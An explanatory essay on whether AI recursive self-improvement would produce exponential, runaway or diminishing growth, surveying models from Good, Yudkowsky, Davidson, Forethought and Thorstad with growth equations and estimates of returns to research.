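# Would recursive self-improvement in AI be exponential and uniform? Growth curves, uneven progress and autocatalytic instability

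## The feedback loop in AI research and what is in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones, though people may still do much of the work. The process forms a feedback loop because each gain in capability also improves the means of making further gains. Researchers disagree about how this loop would affect the pace of AI progress. Some expect capability to grow faster and faster. Others expect a boost that soon fades, or uneven progress in which a few abilities improve quickly and the rest hold back overall progress.

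The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

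In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Oxford researcher Ord identifies iteration as a step that Good left implicit. The first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Iteration alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the gains might shrink with each step. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 110, and each later machine adds half as many points as the one before it, giving 115, then 117.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the scores never exceed 120. If each machine instead improves on its maker by 10 per cent, the twenty-fifth successor scores above 1,000. Good's premises fit both series. Which one occurs depends on how fast improvement gets harder as the machines get better, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not settle that.

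Good had seen part of the difficulty. In 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he had written that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine can design a better one. Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he was more careful. There he imagined teaching a machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one, but he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as information retrieval. He even wondered in a note whether a brain above a certain size, natural or artificial, would run into insuperable problems of organisation. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. (He also guessed that all this would come to pass in 1978.)

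Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's intelligence explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find, or if the loop hits a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole process however fast the other parts become.

### Speed-up, acceleration and explosion

Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Ord uses the term broadly, to include research that humans still do almost entirely as well as research that AI does alone, systems that modify their own files as well as those that build a new model from scratch, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a narrower sense to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, for whom self-improvement had to expand a system's capacity to improve and not just its performance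 on tasks. Other writers keep the term for full automation.

The broad sense usefully leaves the outcome open, but Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost every technology in history qualifies if it need only contribute to its own improvement. The presence of a loop therefore shows very little about its strength. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that a rising share of AI work in AI research does not demonstrate a sustained process, and that a better component does not necessarily improve a system's general ability to do research. AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres can form the loop together, so the process does not require a single program that rewrites its own code.

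A feedback loop in AI research could produce different results. The mildest is a one-off speed-up, in which AI makes research faster by some multiple but doesn't change the shape of the growth curve. The speed-up could still be large. In Ord's example, research becomes ten times faster, so the world gets a decade of human-paced progress every year.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI being sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without growth in any outside input, such as human labour or the computing power used for training. The test is whether the percentage rate of improvement still rises when the number of researchers and chips stays constant. Full automation does not guarantee that it will. A laboratory could hand every research task to AI, reach ten times its old pace, and then slow down year after year as good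 ideas ran short.

"Intelligence explosion" usually means, loosely, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, but definitions differ. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which Ord calls singular growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set no threshold and would count a large enough speed-up as an explosion even if no further acceleration followed. People who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

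### Software, chip design and chip production

Good wrote about machines designing machines but did not say which part of the machine would improve. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops by what the AI works on.

In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms, better data and better ways of refining a model after its main training, and the resulting model works on the next round of software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (AI chip design), TSMC (manufacturing) and ASML (manufacturing equipment). The same number of factories then produces more computing power, which is used to train more capable AI and run more copies of it to work on chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips are used for AI that designs better robots.

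| Loop | Main delay in one trip round | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model; much less for refinements after training | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months, to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

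The last column measures room in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. All these figures are judgements by Davidson and colleagues from March 2025. They call the numbers very rough, are especially uncertain about the software limit, and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

Davidson and colleagues are least confident that the software loop will keep accelerating, although it has the shortest delay. Software research depends on new ideas, which may run out. Physical production is closer to copying, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots as long as raw materials last, and better robots would increase output further. They still expect the software loop to start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data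 needed to automate them. The later loops would then add to it. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent with the software and chip technology loops running together, and at about 90 per cent with all three.

Investment creates another feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, or raises the output of the whole economy, and the proceeds buy more chips and data, which raise capability again. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop does not require better algorithms, so capability could in principle accelerate through investment alone, even if AI contributed nothing to research.

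### Three questions about the loop

AI systems already write code, run experiments and find better algorithms for AI research, but they do not carry out that research alone. The dispute is over what would happen as their share of the work grew: what curve capability would follow over time, whether improvement would be uniform, and whether feedback would amplify small changes.

Most of the mathematics about the curve starts from one equation:

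dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.4 if p is 0.5, by 2 if p is 1, and by 4 if p is 2. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so capability initially grows at 10 per cent a year in all three cases.

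| p | Solution (t in years) | A at year 5 | A at year 9 | A at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A = (1 + t/20)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 1 | A = e^(t/10) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| 2 | A = 1/(1 − t/10) | 2.00 | 10.0 | None: A becomes infinite at year 10 |

With p at 0.5, capability keeps rising, but its growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year to 5 per cent by year 20. With p at 1, the rate stays at 10 per cent, which is what "exponential" means. With p at 2, the rate rises with capability, reaching 100 per cent a year by year 9, and capability becomes infinite at year 10. Hardly anyone takes that infinity literally, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. The usual view is that some limit the equation omits would take effect before then. The equation can still describe a long period of growth before that limit well.

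The exponent is hard to estimate from the early years of the table, because after five years the slowest and fastest curves differ by less than a third, and measurements of AI capability are rough. The exponent may also change. Cunningham and colleagues treat the corresponding quantity as an elasticity, the percentage by which progress speeds up when the technology improves by 1 per cent. They warn that it can exceed 1 for a while and then fall, so acceleration now does not guarantee acceleration later.

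The equation also precisely distinguishes a speed-up from an acceleration. Making research ten times as fast multiplies k by ten and leaves p unchanged. The change in k can matter more than the exponent for a long time. With p at 0.5 and k raised from 0.1 to 1, capability reaches about 30 by year 9, three times the level of the p = 2 curve in the table. Growth can therefore be very fast even while its percentage rate falls. A further complication is the time taken by each trip round the loop, which Ord calls the generation time.

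Representing capability as a single number A assumes that all capabilities improve together, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They show that the narrow capabilities, which are all the feedback loop needs to continue, could accelerate while the broad ones did not. They expect the fastest gains where a computer can easily check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics. Progress could also differ between developers. According to Ord, recursive self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival only a few months behind it.

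That widening gap is one example of feedback enlarging a small difference. In chemistry, a process is autocatalytic if its own product speeds it up. AI research is autocatalytic to the extent that more capable AI speeds it up. Such a process need not be unstable, since each gain might lead to a smaller one until the effect died away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs the strength of the feedback against the growing difficulty of research. In its analysis, self-amplification begins when the system crosses a stability boundary, which need not coincide with any particular level of intelligence. A modestly capable AI in a tight feedback loop could cross that boundary even if a far more capable one in a slow or obstructed loop did not.

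There are three broad, competing views on these questions. On the runaway view, better AI raises research productivity faster than research gets harder, so p stays above 1 for much of AI's improvement. On the diminishing-returns view, the growing difficulty outweighs the productivity gains, so even fully automated research would slow down after an initial speed-up. A third view is that the slowest steps (experiments, chip supply or human judgement) would limit the overall pace, and that progress would be uneven because AI can speed up some of the work far more than the rest.

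These views can all be right at different times. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion multiplies effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows. Later the chip loops take over, somewhat slowly at first because chips take months to print and factories take years to build, and eventually extremely fast.

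## The case that self-improvement would run away

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gave an early argument for the runaway view. Its key quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using what it already has to create larger brains, faster brains or better mind designs. Such gains differ from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy that runs on software copies of human brains and concluded that it would double within months, but no mind in his model is cleverer than a person or tries to build a cleverer one.

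Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in such a pile dies away if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it produces more than one. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, and the pile needed them to bring the average above one. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the pile as a simple case in which the size of the return and the delay before it arrives both matter, not as evidence about AI.

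A return on cognitive investment well below 1 gives what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". Many search problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might gain only log(w). Reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)), and the series soon levels off. With w at 100 and natural logarithms, it runs 4.61, 4.65, 4.65. A return slightly above 1 gives "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although many clever people reinvest what they discover, and on this view (which Yudkowsky associates with Hanson) AI would gradually shift it to a faster exponential. A return far above 1 gives an intelligence explosion.

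Yudkowsky's evidence for the explosion comes from human ancestry. Further gains in cognitive performance did not require exponentially more natural selection, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. In a post introducing the paper, he also argued from brain size. Brains take a lot of resources to grow and feed, so selection should hold them at the size where more tissue would use more than its benefits justify. Hominid brains kept growing, which he takes as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because its wiring had improved.

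Natural selection produced those results without a feedback loop, since smarter hominids did not make mutation and selection work any better. Human inventors have had only a partial feedback loop. The gains from agriculture, science and computers compounded, but they did not let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their neurons run. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expects its growth curve to lie far above the human one. He also expects that an AI, like a competent investor and unlike a pile of uranium bricks, would work around obstacles.

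This is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Yudkowsky calls the short form of the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", though he reports that a fuller analysis reaches roughly the same conclusion. He also admits that nobody understands the space of possible minds as well as Fermi understood neutrons. To address this, he proposes that each side state its position as an explicit return curve, so that historical evidence could count against it.

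### From Jones's equation to a threshold

Later work on the runaway view took that route, using a curve from the economics of growth. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson introduce the logic with a toy case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

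Suppose that each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second then needs three papers, which take a month and a half, the third takes about five weeks, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total.

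The runaway view accepts that ideas get harder to find. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, the doubled workforce completes it in the same time. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less work than that, and slows down if it takes more.

The economist Charles Jones published the general form in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Jones uses A for the level of technology, L for the number of researchers and δ for the productivity of each. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers working at once makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises if L stays constant. A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. Jones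 attributed the steady growth of the past to the growing number of researchers.

AI changes what L depends on. As Ord sets out, recent models let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and assume that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software turns it into work:

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

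dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, δC^λ is also constant and plays the part of k in the equation dA/dt = kA^p. The growth exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

It exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or in other words when λ/β exceeds 1.

The ratio λ/β equals r, the returns to research, which economists can estimate from past human research. Suppose that the number of researchers, L, and the level of technology, A, each grow at a steady percentage rate. Technology grows at the rate δ L^λ A^(−β), which is steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. So λ times the growth rate of researchers must equal β times the growth rate of technology, and technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of researchers. When the number of researchers grows exponentially, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so technology also doubles λ/β times for each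 doubling of cumulative research, which is the definition of r. Hence p exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

The equation also reveals a gap in the argument from evolution. Natural selection is a roughly constant input, so L is fixed. If hominid intelligence rose by equal percentages in equal times, β is 0 and p is 1 + λ, which means an explosion once intelligence drives its own improvement. If it rose by equal amounts, β is 1 and p is λ, which means exponential growth at best. Fossils provide no scale of intelligence that could distinguish the two cases.

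Each doubling of A multiplies the time to the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). The table compares two values of r, with λ set to 1 for simplicity and the first doubling after full automation assumed to take a month. An r of 0.7 makes β about 1.43 and p about 0.57, while an r of 3 makes β about 0.33 and p about 1.67.

| Doubling | Days taken if r = 0.7 | Days taken if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
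| Second | 41 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 4.8 |

Five doublings, which make software 32 times as good, take about ten months below the threshold and about two and a half months above it. If r stayed at 3, infinitely many more doublings would follow within about another week, so r would have to fall before then. Even the slower case gives a roughly thirtyfold gain within a year, which Forethought compares with the recent yearly improvement of leading AI systems from better software and more hardware together. In this scenario the gain would come from software alone, at a time when AI could already do all the research.

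### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. The best data come from computer vision, where the research group Epoch AI measured input by the number of researchers. Training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, meaning that the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4.

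Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for Boolean satisfiability, a standard class of logic problem. Forethought very roughly estimates r at 4 for algorithms in general, because their median efficiency rose by 28 per cent a year while programming jobs and computing degrees grew by about 7 per cent. The figure for computer chips is higher still, since computing power per dollar doubled roughly five times for each doubling of cumulative research on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022.

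The vision figure needs adjusting both up and down before it applies to a software-only explosion. It leaves out improvements that AI developers make after a model's main training, and it counts only reductions in the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard, not the new abilities that better software brings. With these included, Forethought's best guess for r was 1 to 4. But the researchers behind the historical gains had more computing power for experiments every year, and the scenario assumes that this growth stops. Adjusting for that lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

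Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, took the adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | Change | Running estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | Starting point | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
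| Computing power for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger hardware to design for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles in image recognition. Epoch estimated nine months, while OpenAI, which tracked a fixed level of performance, estimated 16 months. Most of the other factors are informed guesses. For the factor of 2, small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose a value in between.

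Davidson and Houlden estimate that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They put the probability that progress would at first accelerate after full automation at about 60 per cent, up from the 50 per cent that Davidson and colleagues gave earlier in 2025. The 60 per cent follows almost directly from the range. They set its ends at a third of 1.2 and three times 1.2 and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 per cent of it above 1. With a central value below 1, the same method would have made acceleration less likely than not.

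Even at 1.2, the acceleration is slight. Davidson and Houlden model research with two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power for experiments, each with a share of one half, so extra labour adds less than in the simpler equation. Their central values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. Multiplying λ by the labour share gives 0.3, so the growth exponent is 1 + 0.3 − 0.25, or 1.05. Each doubling of software would take only about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

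### How large a software explosion would be

The forecast also depends on how much research speeds up immediately when AI takes over and how much room software has left to improve. Davidson and Houlden define the starting point as AI that can replace each of a company's human researchers with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. They expect software progress to become only about eight times as fast, with a range from 2 to 32, because parallel work overlaps and experiments still need computing power. Interviews with five AI researchers implied a speed-up of about 10 times when they were asked directly and 28 times when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gave 15. They chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

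To estimate how much further efficiency could improve, they start from the human brain. A person's learning up to the age of 30 takes about 10^24 computing operations, and they suppose that the first AI to automate research fully would need 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency by about four factors of ten, or between two and six once they allow for uncertainty. Beyond that, an AI could learn from more and better data than a person meets in a lifetime, without the physical constraints on neurons. They guess that this adds another four to ten factors of ten, for a total of 6 to 16, and call the number a massive remaining uncertainty. Forethought also gives a general reason to expect plenty of room for improvement, which is that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible.

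Davidson and Houlden then drew values at random from all these ranges and ran the model many times. They measured the results in years of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, attributing half of that progress to software and half to computing power.

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
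| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could barely stay on topic, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came another three years after ChatGPT. An explosion of the more likely size would bring a similar jump within a year, starting from AI that already matches human researchers. Davidson and Houlden doubt that thirty years of progress could happen in one year without a radically new approach to AI. They are more cautious than Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) treated a transition within days or weeks as plausible. They also give only about a 20 per cent chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others.

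In the central case, most of the progress comes from the initial speed-up. They estimate that software had recently been doubling about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring 32 doublings in the first year, equal to four years of overall progress. When their equations include the feedback, the central values give only about 26 doublings, or a little over three years' progress. The pace rises at first, but by no more than about a sixth, because r falls steadily as software approaches its limits and drops from 1.2 to 1 a sixth of the way there. The larger explosions come from runs in which r starts well above 1.2 and the limits are far away. A 60 per cent chance of three years' progress in one year is therefore mainly a forecast of a large initial speed-up, and much weaker support for a runaway.

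### Objections and replies

All of this treats efficiency as a stand-in for intelligence. Ord points out that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers soars but none of them gets any cleverer. He considers this roughly a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do both. However, the lower bound shows that an explosion is coming only if r exceeds 1 on efficiency gains alone. Davidson and Houlden check this and think it fairly likely, with an r of about 1 to 2, but they omit the deductions for constant computing power and fixed hardware that they make in their main estimate. Applying those deductions, which means multiplying by three quarters and then by nine sixteenths, lowers the range to about 0.4 to 0.8. On these figures, the software-only case depends on also counting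 gains in ability, and so on a rough estimate of how many extra researchers a gain in ability is worth.

Full automation is another assumption. If people remain necessary for some tasks, those tasks could hold back the rest. Forethought replies that researchers could then give all their time to the tasks that AI cannot do, so progress would speed up before automation was complete. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which AI at first adds 10 per cent to the usual pace of progress, and its contribution grows over five years. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose from under 20 per cent to about 32 per cent. They attribute the rise to their choice of inputs, because a model that starts earlier has software further from its limits and so a higher r. This version still assumes that full automation arrives on schedule.

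The most serious problem is that every estimate of r comes from a period when people did the research. Counting researchers misses changes in their quality, and AI researchers may have different strengths from the humans they replace. The method also relies on steady growth. When the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at constant rates, which is called a balanced growth path, economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from the data. That ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence on λ. A sudden 900-fold increase in research labour would be very far from steady growth, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the return to research away from the balanced path still needs to be measured.

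In Forethought's formula, each doubling of cumulative research brings a fixed number of doublings in performance. Forethought defends this general form by pointing to similar patterns in other technologies. Transistors and solar panels have followed such a pattern for decades, though their curves relate cost to cumulative production. Forethought answers the objection that computing power would no longer be growing by arguing that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. It concedes that the question is open and that its formula is one of the likelier sources of a mistake that would overturn the analysis.

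Training time, the main delay in the software loop, is a more practical obstacle. Developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training. In Forethought's example, a thirtyfold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for improving the AI. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their forecasting model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. The forecasts barely changed, but they assume that training can keep getting shorter as long as progress accelerates.

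Growth might run away even if software alone does not cross the threshold. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, and an economy that spends part of its extra output on more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these feedback loops overcomes diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced singular growth within six years. They find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

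## The case that returns diminish and growth does not run away

Some sceptics of runaway growth expect steady exponential growth, while others expect the percentage growth rate to shrink or capability to level off at a ceiling. Writers often treat these outcomes as one, although they lead to very different futures. In the table, each outcome starts from a capability of 1 and a growth rate of 10 per cent a year.

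| Outcome | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth (p = 1) | 7 | 23 | 46 |
| Slower growth (p = 0.5) | 8 | 43 | 180 |
| Linear growth (p = 0) | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| Levelling off at a ceiling of 50 | 7 | 25 | Never |

The last row follows a logistic curve, whose growth rate falls towards zero as capability nears the ceiling. The curve stays close to the exponential through the first tenfold gain, so years of rapid growth cannot rule out a ceiling. Capability could still grow explosively before nearing that ceiling, which is why Davidson and Houlden's forecasts can include both an explosion and a ceiling.

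### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued for slow growth in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He claimed that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain specialises in the problems of human life, and if placed in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea, it might not last more than a few days. Much of what people can do also comes from outside their brains, from language, books, tools and institutions that took thousands of years to build. Improving a machine's brain would not remove the limits set by its surroundings.

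Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, since its discoveries lead to instruments and computers that help make more discoveries. The number of researchers had been doubling every 15 to 20 years and their computers had improved exponentially, yet by his account progress had stayed roughly linear. He argued that this was because the easy discoveries had been made, large fields were hard to coordinate, and each new researcher needed longer training.

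If AI research followed that pattern, its feedback loop would be very weak. Linear progress would require exponentially growing research effort. If an AI's research effort rose in proportion to its capability, linear gains in capability would produce only linear growth in effort. Progress would then fall below linear unless people kept adding chips and researchers.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considers a slightly more favourable case, in which the speed of improvement rises with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence then grows like T log T, where T is time. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, it would grow by a factor of 2.2, compared with 2 under linear growth. The post draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a computation can achieve with more resources. Its author thinks it very plausible that designing machines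 has the same kind of diminishing returns as playing chess, but admits that nobody can know.

Yudkowsky replied to Chollet later in 2017 that human intelligence is general in the sense that matters, because brains that evolved on the savannah went on to design spacecraft, while chimpanzee brains did not. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, without using any of the knowledge human players had built up over centuries. The feedback loop in science is only partial, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2013.

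Go is an unusually favourable example for that reply. A program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, while an AI researcher has to wait for experiments. Chollet's evidence is also shaky, because "linear progress" means little without a unit. The number of transistors on a chip rose exponentially over the same decades in which life expectancy rose roughly linearly.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

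In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants more than most sceptics do, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. That would require rapid growth to last through many rounds of improvement, and rapid growth often stops. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a famous model published in 1960 it would have become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

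Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth would run away. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, and that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. He also argues that physical limits rule out some routes to improvement, and that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing resources behind it.

His example of a physical limit is the computer chip. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into the same space makes overheating harder to avoid. This is a good argument that today's kind of chip has a ceiling, but it leaves open how much software can still improve.

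Thorstad's last reason relies on a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. Thorstad adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

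This result comes partly from the choice of scale. The Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The runaway argument also doesn't depend on intelligence growing in proportion to computing power, since a labour explosion requires more AI researchers but not cleverer ones. Thorstad's objection is stronger against predictions of a vastly superior mind, which were his target.

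Thorstad is also unimpressed by the positive case for such a mind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set the speed of improvement equal to design effort, weighted by its quality, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that one unit of improvement takes. To show that recalcitrance could be low, he imagined a computer emulation of a human brain that engineers quickly simplify and speed up, and an AI that gains knowledge by training on far more text. Thorstad finds both believable, but he argues that any new technology has easy improvements soon after its invention. Bostrom conceded that returns on improving emulations might soon diminish. Thorstad objects in a similar way to the philosopher David Chalmers, whose example of Alan Turing's part in creating the first computers comes from the very start of a field, when easy discoveries remain.

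### Falling productivity and a growing research force

Thorstad's best-documented reason is that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are shrewder and live deeper. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the effect in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing a field's progress with the research that went into it. As Thorstad reports, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.5 per cent a year. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued only because the industry devoted far more labour and capital to research.

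Other fields show the same decline. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while the growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad sees no reason why research done by AI would escape this, because easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. He allows one partial exception, since some of the decline comes from the difficulty of mastering a growing body of knowledge, and AI would be good at mastering it.

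Falling research productivity does not by itself determine whether growth runs away, as Moore's law shows. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore brought about five doublings of chip capacity, so r, the returns to research, was about 5. That is far above the threshold of 1 for runaway growth, even though Moore's law is a standard example of falling productivity. Growth did not explode because people, not chips, did the research. If the research force had doubled every time chip capacity did, it would have grown about three million-fold instead of eighteen-fold.

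The same comparison works for software in Jones's equation. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and software becomes a thousand times as efficient. With λ at 0.6, the larger research force makes progress about 63 times as fast. If β is 0.2, research productivity falls to a quarter of its old level, and the growth rate still rises to 16 times what it was. If β is 0.8, productivity falls to about one 250th, and the growth rate drops to a quarter. Even a slow decline in productivity does become large over many rounds of improvement, as Thorstad argues, but the research force compounds over the same rounds.

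This is the best answer to his argument, and Eth and Davidson base their case on it. Thorstad allows for it in a footnote, where he limits his claim to what a fixed amount of research can produce. But his demand for strong evidence still has force. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is only 1.2, which may support a brief acceleration but is weak evidence for growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

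The answer also assumes that extra AI researchers contribute enough. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because it would think about ten times as fast and never stop. Patel also expects AI to improve at research as quickly as it did at mathematics, because in both fields it can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check.

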